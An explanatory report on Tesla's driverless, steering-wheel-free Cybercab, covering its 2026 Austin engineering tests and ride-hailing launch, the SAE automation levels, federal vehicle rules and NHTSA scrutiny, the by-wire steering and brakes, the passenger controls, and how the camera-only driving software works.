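# Tesla's Cybercab: the 2026 Austin road tests and the rules for cars without a steering wheel

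## The Austin road tests and the terms needed to follow them

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla designed as a driverless taxi. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In late June 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun testing the first production Cybercab on public roads in Austin, Texas, where it also builds the car. Tesla already ran a ride-hailing service in the city, called Robotaxi, with ordinary Tesla SUVs. Cybercabs joined that service on September 3, 2026, and in November Tesla invited orders for the car. Each step raised the question of whether American vehicle rules, many of which assume a human driver, allow such a car on the road.

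### The announcement and its date

Tesla announced on X that "engineering tests of the first production Cybercab have begun in Austin," according to Electrek's *Tesla begins ‘engineering tests’ of first production Cybercab in Austin*. The post included a video, which Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab autonomous test video hints at trademark obsession with cabin safety*, timed at 26 seconds and Hogan, in *Tesla Starts Testing Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab On Austin Streets. Can It Match Waymo?*, at 27. Tesla filmed it from inside the car, which turns and changes lanes in daylight city traffic. The left seat is empty, and a safety monitor, Tesla's term for an employee who rides along to watch the car and stop it if necessary, sits in the right. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, reposted the news and stressed that the cars had no steering wheel or pedals, according to *特斯拉无方向盘出租车路测，马斯克称Cybercab已无踏板方向盘*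 (2026), a post by the Chinese car-review account 麻辣车评.

The video is good evidence that a car without manual controls (the steering wheel, pedals and other devices a person uses to drive) moved through real traffic, but it is poor evidence of anything more. Tesla chose the 26-second clip, which does not show how long the drive lasted or whether anyone had to step in before or after the footage. Hogan could not establish whether the monitor had any way to control the car.

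Reports put the announcement on three different days. Electrek placed the post "early Monday", June 29, and Hogan, writing on Tuesday, June 30, also gave Monday. Alvarez gave Tuesday. *无方向盘无脚踏板，无人驾驶Cybercab全面量产测试* (2026), by the Guangzhou news outlet 羊城派, dated Tesla's statement to "the 1st". Curry's *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (2026) also reported the tests on July 1.

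Tesla most likely announced the tests on Monday, June 29. 少数派's *特斯拉无方向盘Cybercab奥斯汀启动工程测试* (2026), a one-sentence notice on a Chinese news portal, reported Tesla's post at 14:06 on June 30, which rules out July. If that is China time, as one would expect, it was 1:06 a.m. on Tuesday in Austin, so the only other possibility is that Tesla posted in the first hour of Tuesday. The car may have been on the road for some days before the post, since Tesla wrote that the tests "have begun".

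### Production cars and engineering tests

A "production" Cybercab is one built on the line at Gigafactory Texas, Tesla's Austin plant, to the specification Tesla intends for customers. The term does not refer to the number built. Electrek reported that the first Cybercab without a steering wheel came off that line on February 17, 2026. In April, Tesla told investors that production had started. In June, it tested a car of this kind on public roads for the first time.

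Earlier Cybercabs on public roads had controls such as a steering wheel and pedals. In October 2025 a Tesla enthusiast photographed one in Los Altos, California, ten minutes from the company's engineering headquarters. It had side mirrors, a steering wheel and pedals, and a person in the driver's seat, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads in California for Testing* (2025). Test cars appeared in Austin in December, and by January at least eight were driving there and in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Says Cybercabs ‘Won’t Need’ Steering Wheels for Long* (2026). In April Teslarati, a news site sympathetic to Tesla, reported about 50 Cybercabs on the factory grounds. Most still had steering wheels and pedals, which Tesla had added temporarily to satisfy safety regulations while the cars collected data. The Next Web's *Tesla starts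 testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) reported that prototypes with controls were still driving in several American cities in June.

In earlier Cybercabs, a test driver could grab the steering wheel and steer around a cyclist the software had missed. The June cars were production Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, so nobody inside could intervene that way.

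How many cars took part is uncertain. IT之家's *无方向盘、无踏板，特斯拉Cybercab量产版启动公开道路工程测试* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gave the number as 34, all in downtown Austin, and credited it to unnamed "research". Tesla's statement mentions a single car, and Electrek, Hogan and The Next Web gave no count. A fleet of 34 is possible, since about 50 cars were at the factory in April, though few of those were in production form. The Next Web reported 42 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas but did not separate Cybercabs from other models. Neither Tesla nor a public record has confirmed the figure of 34, so it remains a rumor.

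In an engineering test the maker finds out whether the car works as it should on real roads, before any customer depends on it. Commentators disagreed about which part of the Cybercab most needed this. Electrek took the tests to be mainly about the hardware, since the car uses the same driving software as the Model Y SUVs in Tesla's taxi service, and saw little new on the software side. IT之家 likewise described the aim as proving that the production hardware is reliable in real traffic. But Teslarati's *Tesla sends production Cybercab with no steering wheel, pedals to on-road testing* put the software first, and listed what Tesla would want to know:

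- how many rides the car completes safely;
- how many miles it covers in a row before someone has to intervene;
- which situations give the software the most trouble.

Software that drives a Model Y well has to drive a different car in the Cybercab. The Cybercab is smaller and, as Alvarez pointed out, is Tesla's first front-wheel-drive car. Its cameras sit in different places, and the same command to brake or turn will move it differently. Some of the faults a hardware test finds will therefore be in how the software handles the new hardware. Tesla's post gave no figures on any of Teslarati's three questions.

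A passenger service tests things that engineering runs don't. During engineering runs, Tesla chooses the streets, time and weather, can send a car through the same junction repeatedly, and can call off the run at any point. A taxi has to go where riders ask, find legal places to pick them up, and cope when someone leaves a door open. A two-seat taxi also has to operate without a monitor eventually, since an employee in one seat leaves room for only one passenger.

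### The Model Y service that came first

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about ten Model Ys in the south of the city, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Riders needed an invitation, and most invitations went to people known online for supporting the company. Each ride cost a flat $4.20. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, with limits in bad weather, and each had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

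In September 2025, Electrek recounted, Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat, where a Model Y has its steering wheel and pedals. In December, Musk announced tests with nobody in the car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that the first rides without a monitor followed on January 22, 2026, although Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that this applied to only "a few" of the cars. Electrek cited reports that other cars, with monitors inside, were following some of these cars through the city.

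Two reports of how far the service had come by June 2026 seem to conflict, but both can be true because a few cars can cover a large area thinly. IT之家 wrote that Tesla had extended rides without monitors to the whole city by June 3, including its outskirts and the Interstate 35 corridor, and had opened paid rides to the general public on June 22. Electrek wrote that only a handful of Tesla's cars in Texas were operating without supervisors. The number of cars is a better measure of experience than the size of the service area, and Tesla had far fewer cars than Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Next Web counted 577 Waymo vehicles registered in Texas and 42 Tesla vehicles. According to Electrek, Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week across the United States with no one from the company in the car.

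People use the word "driverless" loosely, so when a report applies it to a Tesla, it helps to check where the nearest employee was. S&P Global used it for the June 2025 service, when every car had an employee in the front seat. Others use it only for cars with no employee inside, though one may still be following in another car or watching a screen in an office.

The main dates, from the unveiling to the end of 2026, are these:

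- **October 10, 2024.** Musk unveils the Cybercab at an event called "We, Robot". As Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, recalled, Musk said it would probably reach production before 2027, at under $30,000.
- **June 22, 2025.** The Robotaxi service opens in Austin with Model Ys and safety monitors.
- **January 22, 2026.** Some Robotaxi Model Ys begin carrying riders without a monitor in the car.
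- **February 17, 2026.** The first Cybercab without a steering wheel leaves the production line.
- **June 29, 2026.** Tesla announces the engineering tests, which some reports date to June 30 or July 1.
- **September 3, 2026.** The Cybercab joins the paid service in Austin. Musk sent out dozens of them that day, according to Fortune (2026).
- **November 2026.** Tesla invites orders for the car.

### Levels of automation

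Engineers and regulators describe self-driving cars with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and differ in how driving is divided between the person and the machine.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives. The car may warn, or act for a moment. | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed, and the person does the rest. | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
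| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, while the person watches the road throughout and remains the driver. | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in customers' cars |
| 3 | The car drives in certain conditions. The person may look away but must take over when the car signals. | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for slow traffic on some freeways |
| 4 | The car drives, and deals with its own failures, within stated limits. | Waymo's robotaxis |
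| 5 | The car drives wherever and whenever a competent person could. | None in service |

Level 4 is the level that matters for the Cybercab. At this level, an automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no person standing ready to take over. (SAE also uses the name for Level 3 systems, which do need someone ready.) Its operating limits are the roads, areas, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. If the ADS cannot continue because a sensor has failed or a storm has pushed conditions past those limits, it has to reach a safe stop by itself. That may mean pulling over to the curb or, where nothing better is possible, stopping in the lane.

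Level 2 and Level 4 systems differ in who must handle the system's failures, so a Level 2 system does not become Level 4 just by driving better. Suppose low sun blinds a camera. In a Level 2 car, the software may misread the road and give no warning. The design allows for that because a person is watching and will correct the mistake. A Level 4 car cannot rely on such a person, so the system itself must detect that its view is impaired, determine whether it can continue, and get the car out of harm's way if it cannot.

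A good record at Level 2 is weak evidence of how safe a car will be at Level 4. The record reflects both the software and the attentive driver, and some of the worst moments never became crashes because the driver stepped in. The two levels are easy to confuse because Tesla calls both its driver-assistance product and the system in its taxis Full Self-Driving.

Under SAE's standard, J3016, a system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, not on whether it has been shown to work. A test car keeps that level even with someone aboard to supervise it. The Cybercab of June 2026 could therefore be a Level 4 vehicle by design while Tesla still had to show that it could operate without the employee in the right-hand seat. It could hardly have been a Level 2 vehicle, which requires a person in the car to be driving.

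### Who makes the rules

In the United States, federal law governs how makers build cars, and the states govern how people and companies use them on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules that every new vehicle sold in the country must meet. One, for example, requires a passenger car's main brakes to have a foot control. The states register vehicles, license drivers, write the traffic laws and decide whether a company may run cars with no driver. Under a system known as self-certification, the maker declares that a car meets the federal standards, and often that declaration is the only assurance that a new car on the road complies. Unlike authorities in Europe, NHTSA does not inspect and approve a new model before it goes on sale. It checks afterwards, and can buy cars and test them, demand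 documents, open an investigation and order a recall.

Several other documents are easy to mistake for a federal finding that the Cybercab is safe. Teslarati called Tesla's declaration that its Robotaxi platform is Level 4 a "self-certification". That declaration concerns the driving system and is separate from certifying the car under the FMVSS. The site also reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had given the Cybercab a certificate of conformity, allowing it to "enter the stream of commerce". Carmakers need that certificate before they sell a car, but it covers compliance with emissions law, not whether a car without a brake pedal is legal.

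NHTSA can change the requirements a manufacturer must meet in two ways. It can grant an exemption, which temporarily allows the manufacturer to build a limited number of vehicles that do not meet specified standards. Or it can rewrite a standard, after first publishing a proposed rule for public comment. The existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect. A few days before the Austin tests, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. The Next Web correctly called this a proposal, but Alvarez wrote that the agency "has updated its rules".

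The tests could go ahead without such a change because, since 2015, federal law has let established carmakers test or evaluate vehicles that do not meet the standards on public roads, provided they agree not to sell them afterwards. Counting a commercial taxi service as "testing" requires a very broad reading of the word. On September 4, the day after Cybercabs began carrying the public, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car complies with federal rules, because it lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal that those rules typically require (Fortune, 2026).

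## The car: which controls are missing and what does their work

The Cybercab is a small two-door coupe with a large trunk. One electric motor sits between the front wheels, and the main battery forms the cabin floor, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters, police and tow crews. The space under the hood holds a second, 48-volt battery and the air-conditioning compressor, so all luggage goes in the back. The outer panels are plastic. Inside, both seats face one wide touchscreen, and there is no glove box. The powered doors swing outward and upward, and the nearer one opens by itself when the car detects the phone of the person who booked the ride.

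### Size, weight and range

Most of the published figures come from Tesla's filing with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Electrek and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) listed the main ones in June. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) gives the dimensions and trunk capacity.

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Width and height | 69 in. and 55.4 in. |
| Weight, empty | 3,113 lb |
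| Maximum weight, loaded | 3,730 lb |
| Motor | 163 kW (219 hp) |
| Battery | 326 volts, 146 amp-hours (about 48 kWh) |
| Range in laboratory tests | 418 miles combined, 375 miles highway |
| Trunk | 20.2 cubic feet, up to 220 lb |

The difference between the two weights is 617 pounds, which is the limit for people and luggage combined. With the trunk loaded to its limit, that leaves just under 200 pounds per rider. Electrek called the empty weight substantial for a two-seater, while Motor1's *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs* described the car as one of the lightest electric vehicles on the road. Both descriptions are fair, since batteries add a lot of weight, but the Cybercab is still about 750 pounds lighter than the basic Tesla Model 3.

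The Cybercab will probably travel less than 418 miles on a charge, because that figure is a laboratory result. The EPA reduces laboratory results, usually by about 30 percent, to get the range on a new car's window sticker, which would leave 293 miles. EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP, Front-Wheel Drive* (2026) also gives an expected sticker range closer to 300 miles.

The Cybercab uses little energy, but its reported consumption is lower than the EPA filing would suggest. newmobility.news' *Tesla Cybercab certified as the most efficient EV ever built* (2026) put it at 165 watt-hours per mile, which Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, confirmed. The previous best, the Lucid Air Pure, uses 230. According to the EPA filing, recharging the Cybercab took 53.4 kWh from the wall, or 128 watt-hours for each of the 418 laboratory miles. The usual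 30 percent reduction in range would raise that to 182. The EPA may have applied a smaller reduction, which would mean a range of about 323 miles, or the 165 figure may leave out the energy lost in charging. Even at 182, the Cybercab would use less energy per mile than the Lucid, though the Lucid is a much larger car that seats five.

The charge port is low on the rear bumper. When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, he said it would charge wirelessly and have no plug, but someone has to connect a cable to the production car. The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* suggests that Tesla may have put the port there so that a machine could eventually connect the cable. Tesla gives no charging speed in either guide.

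### What replaces each control

A computer in the Cybercab sends electrical commands to the motors that steer, brake and drive the car. Engineers call this control "by wire". It is separate from how the computer chooses the commands.

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns a shaft, which moves a bar called the rack, which turns the front wheels. An electric motor usually helps, but the driver can still steer if it fails. The Cybercab has a rack but no shaft. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab is the first Tesla with brake-by-wire*, it uses steer-by-wire, which Tesla first developed for its Cybertruck pickup. Tesla's emergency guide supports this, describing the steering wheel in the test cars that have one as "steer-by-wire". If the steering fails completely, nobody in the car can turn the wheels. Rescuers can turn the front tires by hand, but only once the car has stopped.

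A brake pedal normally pushes a piston that forces fluid through pipes to the wheels, where pads squeeze a spinning disc. The Cybercab has the pads and discs but no fluid or pipes. Collins (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Isn’t Just Missing a Steering Wheel*, described a small electric actuator at each wheel that presses the pads directly. Collins relied on a video of a partly assembled car at the September launch, not on a Tesla document. But according to *Cybercab's Engineering Explained* (2026), a blog post by the vendor BASENOR, Musk also spoke of electric brakes doing away with hydraulic plumbing. Such brakes have little history on the road, and Collins named only one earlier production car with them, a Chery released this year.

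The brake pads probably do less than half of the braking, because the motor also slows the front wheels by running as a generator, which returns energy to the battery.

The accelerator is the easiest control to remove because in most modern cars the pedal is already just a sensor. In the Cybercab, the computer sets the motor's power directly. The car has only one motor, so if the motor or its electronics fail, the car has to coast to the side of the road on its remaining speed.

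The driver of an electric car uses a gear selector to choose Park, Reverse, Neutral or Drive. The Cybercab shifts by itself, for example into Park when it picks someone up. A shifting failure matters most after the car has stopped, because the car needs low-voltage power to shift into Neutral. Tesla warns that pushing the car in any other gear can overheat the motor.

In place of mirrors, the Cybercab has cameras that give its software a view beside and behind the car. Cameras can fail in ways that mirrors can't. Electrek noted that the side views on a Cybercab's screen, filmed by a rider in September, appeared to be frozen on a place the car had already left. The fault may have been only in the display, but software steering by a frozen picture would miss a cyclist coming up alongside. Riders also can't turn the air conditioning off completely because, according to Tesla, the airflow helps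 "maintain visibility for Cybercab".

### A brake failure at 40 mph

Engineers deal with failures like these through redundancy, which means having a second part that can take over when one fails. According to a Tesla plan quoted by The Autopian, a car with "connectivity or hardware issues" flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, though whether it can do so depends on which parts still work.

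If the actuator on the right front wheel failed just as the car braked hard from 40 mph on a dry road, the car would need about 100 feet to stop instead of about 67. Tesla has published no figures for this failure, so these are only illustrative. They assume that four working brakes slow the car at 0.8 g (eight-tenths of the pull of gravity) and that the front brakes provide roughly two-thirds of the braking force in a hard stop, so losing one removes about a third of the total. The other three brakes can't make up the difference because their tires are already close to the limit of their grip. In a gentle stop they could, and a passenger might notice nothing.

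The car also pulls to the left, because the right front brake no longer balances the left one. To keep the car straight, the software has to detect the fault within a fraction of a second, then steer slightly to the right or ease off the left brake. Easing off makes the stop even longer. The drive motor can help, because it slows both front wheels equally, but it can do little when the battery is too full to take the energy.

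A fault that disabled all four brakes at once would be far more dangerous. A loss of electrical power could cause one, as could a fault in the computer that commands the actuators. In a car with hydraulic brakes, the driver can still slow the car by pushing hard on the pedal if the power assistance fails. The Cybercab needs a second power supply and a second route for the commands instead.

Tesla has confirmed that the main battery can power the low-voltage system if the 48-volt battery can't, which is why it warns rescuers that cutting the 48-volt battery's cable may not shut the car down. Tesla lists airbags, door locks, lights and the touchscreen among the things the 48-volt battery runs, but does not mention steering or brakes. Steering and brakes probably use the same low-voltage system, though Tesla doesn't confirm this in its guides.

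The Cybertruck is the best clue to how the Cybercab steers. Its steering rack has two motors, each with its own position sensor, and a third sensor to resolve any difference between their readings, as The Autopian reported from a teardown. The Cybercab may well have the same arrangement, but Tesla has not disclosed how many motors steer the car, who makes the brakes, how many computers control them, or whether the four actuators share a power circuit. A Tesla patent summarized in Nebula's *Tesla patents redundant brake-by-wire system with safety checks* has two brake controllers, but they read a driver's pedal, so it is poor evidence about a car without one. NHTSA may learn more than the public has, because in September it ordered Tesla to prove under oath that the car meets federal standards, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*.

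### What a passenger can do

A rider enters a destination in the Robotaxi phone app and can change it there during the trip. The ride begins when everyone has buckled up, the doors and trunk are closed, and someone touches Start Ride on the screen. Riders can adjust the seats, temperature and music. Tesla does not allow children under 13.

To end a ride early, a passenger touches Pull Over on the screen or in the app, and the car should stop at the side of the road as soon as it safely can. Tesla warns that this may take longer on a highway. A physical Stop button between the ceiling lights, for emergencies only, makes the same request, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. Both controls send a request to the software, which still has to find a place to stop, so neither brakes the car directly.

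Tesla tells passengers to pull the door lever all the way up if the car doesn't respond or they are in immediate danger. This releases the door mechanically, even without power, and the car should then stop in its lane, or possibly pull over if it is moving fast. A light pull does nothing during a ride. Stopping the car still depends on the electronics detecting the open door and on the brakes working. By Tesla's description, passengers cannot stop the car without its electronics.

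To get out of a car that has lost power, riders have to lift a heavy door that won't stay up by itself. The window may shatter as the door opens, so Tesla advises riders to turn their heads away.

Passengers can call Tesla's support staff from the touchscreen or by phone, though Tesla tells them to dial 911 first in an emergency. After a crash, the car should automatically unlock its doors and open a voice link to support.

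### The case for leaving the controls out, and the argument over adding them

Tesla's emergency guide also covers the test cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so it shows what else those controls require. The test cars need extra wiring and a structure to hold the steering column. Their left front airbag is in the wheel, and a child seat doesn't fit on that side. Omitting the controls means Tesla has fewer parts to buy and install, and makes the left seat as roomy as the right. Leaving off the mirrors reduces air resistance, and Alvarez gave the car's drag coefficient as below 0.2, an exceptionally low figure. Tesla has not published how much money it saves by omitting the controls.

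The main loss is that nobody can get in and drive a stranded car away. If an ordinary car stalls at a junction, a police officer can put it in neutral and steer while others push. With a Cybercab, the officer has to contact Tesla, show identification to a camera on the door pillar, and ask for control of the car or for help pushing it. Pushing works only if the car has low-voltage power, and the parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph. A tow truck has to carry it with all four wheels off the ground.

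The Cybercab has an on-screen joystick that can replace the steering wheel, at least for short moves. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reported that two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, found it on the touchscreen when they got in, but neither could move the car with it. Tesla has to unlock the joystick, so it is no help to a passenger in moving traffic. The camera views showed Tesla charging stations, so staff may use it to line the car up with a charger. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Has No Steering Wheel or Pedals* (2026) was therefore wrong to conclude that a person could never take over. NHTSA, quoted by WardsAuto, said more precisely that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls".

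Fortune (2025) reported that Moravy defended the design by comparing the car to a plane or a train, where passengers have no control either. The comparison is a good answer to people who would feel uneasy without a steering wheel, but a weaker one on safety, because planes and most trains have trained staff at the controls who can act when the automation fails.

Tesla's leaders disagreed in public about how firmly the company had decided to leave out the steering wheel and pedals. Teslarati reported that executives said after the 2024 unveiling that they had no plans for a version with either. But in October 2025 Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, told Bloomberg that the Cybercab could have both if regulators required them. The next month, Musk told shareholders at their annual meeting that the car would go into production in April 2026 without pedals or a steering wheel.

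Tesla's engineers could build the car either way, so the disagreement was over which version to sell. The cars that began carrying the public in September follow Musk's version. Tesla has not entirely ruled out the other, though. In November it offered private buyers a car that Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, describes as having no steering wheel or pedals "in its normal setup".

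## How the car drives itself

The Cybercab drives itself using cameras, without lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) or radar pointed at the road. Many times a second, a computer turns the images from eight outside cameras into a planned path, then commands the steering, brakes and motor to follow it. Engineers disagree about whether cameras alone are enough, and NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's software performs when the cameras' view is poor.

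### From camera image to brake command

The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras. Two face forward from the windshield. According to *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026), the others are on the front bumper, at the rear, in each door pillar and on each front fender. Notebookcheck also counted eight, and *Cameras*, a page from Tesla's Cybertruck manual, lists the same positions for the pickup. Tesla has not published each camera's field of view or range on the Cybercab. On Tesla's other cars, the pillar cameras cover crossing traffic and the fender cameras face back along the sides. The cabin has a ninth camera and a small radar that gauges a passenger's size so that the airbags inflate correctly.

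Each camera measures the light falling on its sensor and sends the computer a new image dozens of times a second. The software has to infer how far away a car ahead is and whether it has stopped, because no single image records either directly. It uses clues such as where the car's tires meet the road and how quickly the car's image grows. If the Cybercab is traveling at 45 mph, or 20 meters per second, a stopped car 60 meters ahead is 40 meters away a second later and looks 50 percent larger.

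A neural network makes these inferences. It is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers set these by training the network on examples instead of writing rules. Tesla once used several networks to detect lanes, vehicles and open space, and passed their results to handwritten code that chose the car's actions. One of them, the occupancy network, estimated which parts of the space around the car were filled, even if it couldn't identify the object. Tesla presented it in September 2022, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, a personal compilation of the system's technical history.

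Tesla says that since version 12, released in early 2024, a single neural network has handled every step from camera images to driving decisions. Engineers call this design "end to end". It loses less information than an older system, which might have passed on only the label "pedestrian" and a position, leaving out that the person was looking at a phone. But when the car does something wrong, engineers can't trace the mistake to a specific line of code.

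In the example, the network receives the last several seconds of images along with the car's speed and route. It outputs the position and speed the car should have at each point over the next few seconds. This path may end behind the stopped car, or it may move into the next lane if the side and rear images show a gap. Control software then calculates the forces needed to follow the path. Slowing a fully loaded Cybercab by 7 meters per second every second takes about 11,800 newtons, which the software divides between the drive motor and the four electric brakes. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new images, so the car can brake less hard if the one ahead starts moving again.

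### The computer and the software version

The Cybercab has roughly the same computing power as a recent Model Y. Alvarez described its computer as similar to Hardware 4, with updates that Tesla has not disclosed. Tesla began fitting Hardware 4, also called AI4, to new cars in 2023. It has been introducing a revised version, AI4.5, with about 10 percent more computing power and twice the memory. Electrek could not tell which version the Cybercab would get. The extra memory would matter more than the extra speed, because a neural network's parameters must fit in memory. Tesla has delayed the next generation, AI5, until mid-2027.

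Tesla has not said which version of its software the Cybercab runs, but it is probably a build of version 15. The Cybercab shares its driving software with Tesla's Robotaxi Model Ys. *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that those cars were already running an early test build of v15 in July 2026, with about 40 percent of the planned improvements. Customers were still on v14.3.7 in late August, according to Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026).

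The two versions differ a good deal. Musk called v15 a "complete overhaul of the software architecture", according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla links FSD v15 on AI4 to push for unsupervised driving*. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reported that v15's network would have ten times as many parameters. Customers may have begun receiving v15 in November, but the evidence is thin. That date comes from 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, and Musk had forecast a release around the end of the year.

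The software in a Cybercab can't hand the driving back to a person, as it can in a customer's car, so the cameras have to stay clean. Without a camera washer, a splash of mud could take a taxi out of service for the rest of the day. Internet Info Agency wrote that Tesla's taxi Model Ys differ from customers' cars only in their communications equipment, but Teslarati had reported in January that they also had washers for the side and rear cameras. Owners of an ordinary Model Y have to clean those cameras by hand. A Cybercab test car in Massachusetts had a washer built into the housing of its side camera, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab has one important piece that AI4 cars might need*.

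### Training, simulation and maps

The network learns mainly from human driving. Tesla collects video clips from customers' cars and a record of what the driver did. In training, the network receives the images up to some moment and produces a path. A program compares that path with the one the driver took, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over an enormous number of clips. Most driving is uneventful, so much of the work is finding the rare clips the network can learn something from, such as one of a mattress falling off a truck.

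Tesla's fleet gives it more driving video than any competitor has, though less than some reports suggest. Tesla North reported video from "trillions of miles". Tesla has said that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year. At that rate, a trillion miles would take about 13 years, and Tesla keeps video of only a small part of what its cars pass.

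Good drivers seldom drift toward the edge of a lane, so a network that learns by copying them has few clips showing how to recover. After a small error, it can soon be in a situation its training didn't cover. Simulation helps by generating the images the cameras would have produced had the car moved differently. The network's choices then affect what happens next, and training can reward the ones that turn out well. Engineers can also replay a real near miss with the pedestrian stepping out a second earlier, or run a new version through thousands of old situations before releasing it. But a simulator that renders fog or glare wrongly will train the network for conditions that don't exist. Tesla has said it uses simulation in these ways, but it hasn't published how much of the Cybercab's training depended on it or how the car performed.

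Tesla's system relies less on maps than Waymo's does. Waymo surveys a city in advance and gives its cars a detailed three-dimensional map, so the car has a record of a stop sign even when the sun is behind it. Musk has long argued that relying on such maps makes a system brittle, because roads change. The Cybercab needs at least an ordinary road map to plan a route, but Tesla has not disclosed what else its map contains. Some tasks require live images regardless of the map. According to Tesla's plan for emergency crews, as quoted by The Autopian, the car should respond to hand signals and follow a path marked by traffic cones.

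The limited service area probably matters more. Riders can choose only destinations inside the area shown in the app, and the car stays there between bookings, so Tesla can repeatedly test a limited set of junctions. Before the Austin service opened in 2025, Musk said the cars would avoid any junction Tesla wasn't confident they could handle. Customers can use the software in their own cars almost anywhere. Good driving in the service area is therefore weak evidence of how well the software drives outside it.

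### How far ahead the cameras must see

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the total is vt + v²/2a. At 45 mph (20 m/s), braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes 400 ÷ 14, or about 29 meters. The delays below are assumptions, since Tesla has not published the Cybercab's.

| Assumed delay | Before braking | While braking | Total |
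|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 29 m | 39 m (127 ft) |
| 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m (192 ft) |

At about 45 mph, each extra second of delay adds 20 meters, or about four car lengths, to the stopping distance. The delay includes the time to capture an image, run the network and apply the brakes, but the longest part may be the wait until the software is sure enough that the object is real. Tesla rebuilt the programs that run its network for v14.3, the spring 2026 version for customers, and says this improved response, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla teases V15 update with 10x larger unsupervised AI system*. Cutting the computing time by a twentieth of a second would save one meter at this speed, compared with 20 meters for recognizing a hazard a second earlier.

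To stop in time, the software must detect the obstacle and recognize that it is in the way at least 39 or 59 meters before reaching it. In clear daylight, that is well within a modern camera's range. If the camera's image is 2,900 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, again an assumption, a person half a meter wide would span about 28 pixels at 59 meters, which is plenty. On a highway at 70 mph, the stopping distances grow to about 86 and 117 meters, and the same person would span 14 pixels at 117 meters. Fine detail matters more at such distances, and Basenor's *Tesla FSD V14.2.2.5 Arrives for AI4* reported that Tesla upgraded the network in customers' cars in January to use higher-resolution image features.

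Fog changes the result. If a Cybercab doing 45 mph can see only 50 meters ahead and a stopped car appears at that distance, a half-second delay before braking lets it stop with 11 meters to spare. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the Cybercab hits the stopped car at about 25 mph. It could avoid the collision by slowing to 40 mph beforehand, but only if its software detects that visibility has dropped to 50 meters. Visibility can be similarly limited at night, when low-beam headlights on an unlit road may reveal a person in dark clothes only about 50 meters ahead.

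### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla used to combine cameras with other sensors. In 2016 its cars came with eight cameras, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors for judging short distances, according to the technical compilation. It began dropping the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Most of its robotaxi competitors kept a mix of sensor types. The sensor set Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

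Cost was an early argument for using only cameras. Fortune (2025) quoted an admirer who marveled that the Model Y driving itself around Austin was a car anyone could buy for about $38,000. The argument has weakened as lidar has become cheaper. 试驾备忘录 put the price of lidar in China at around 1,000 yuan (about $140), low enough for cars that sell for 100,000 yuan. A taxi in use all day could earn back the cost of even a much more expensive sensor.

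The argument from scale has held up better. Hundreds of thousands of Teslas already on the road have the cameras and the computer, and Fortune pointed out that Tesla could send them new software overnight. Adding lidar to new cars would do nothing for those already sold. This gives Tesla a reason to want its customers' cars to work without lidar, but the Cybercab is a new design that could have included it. The Cybercab does benefit from the training clips, because they come from cars with much the same cameras and no lidar.

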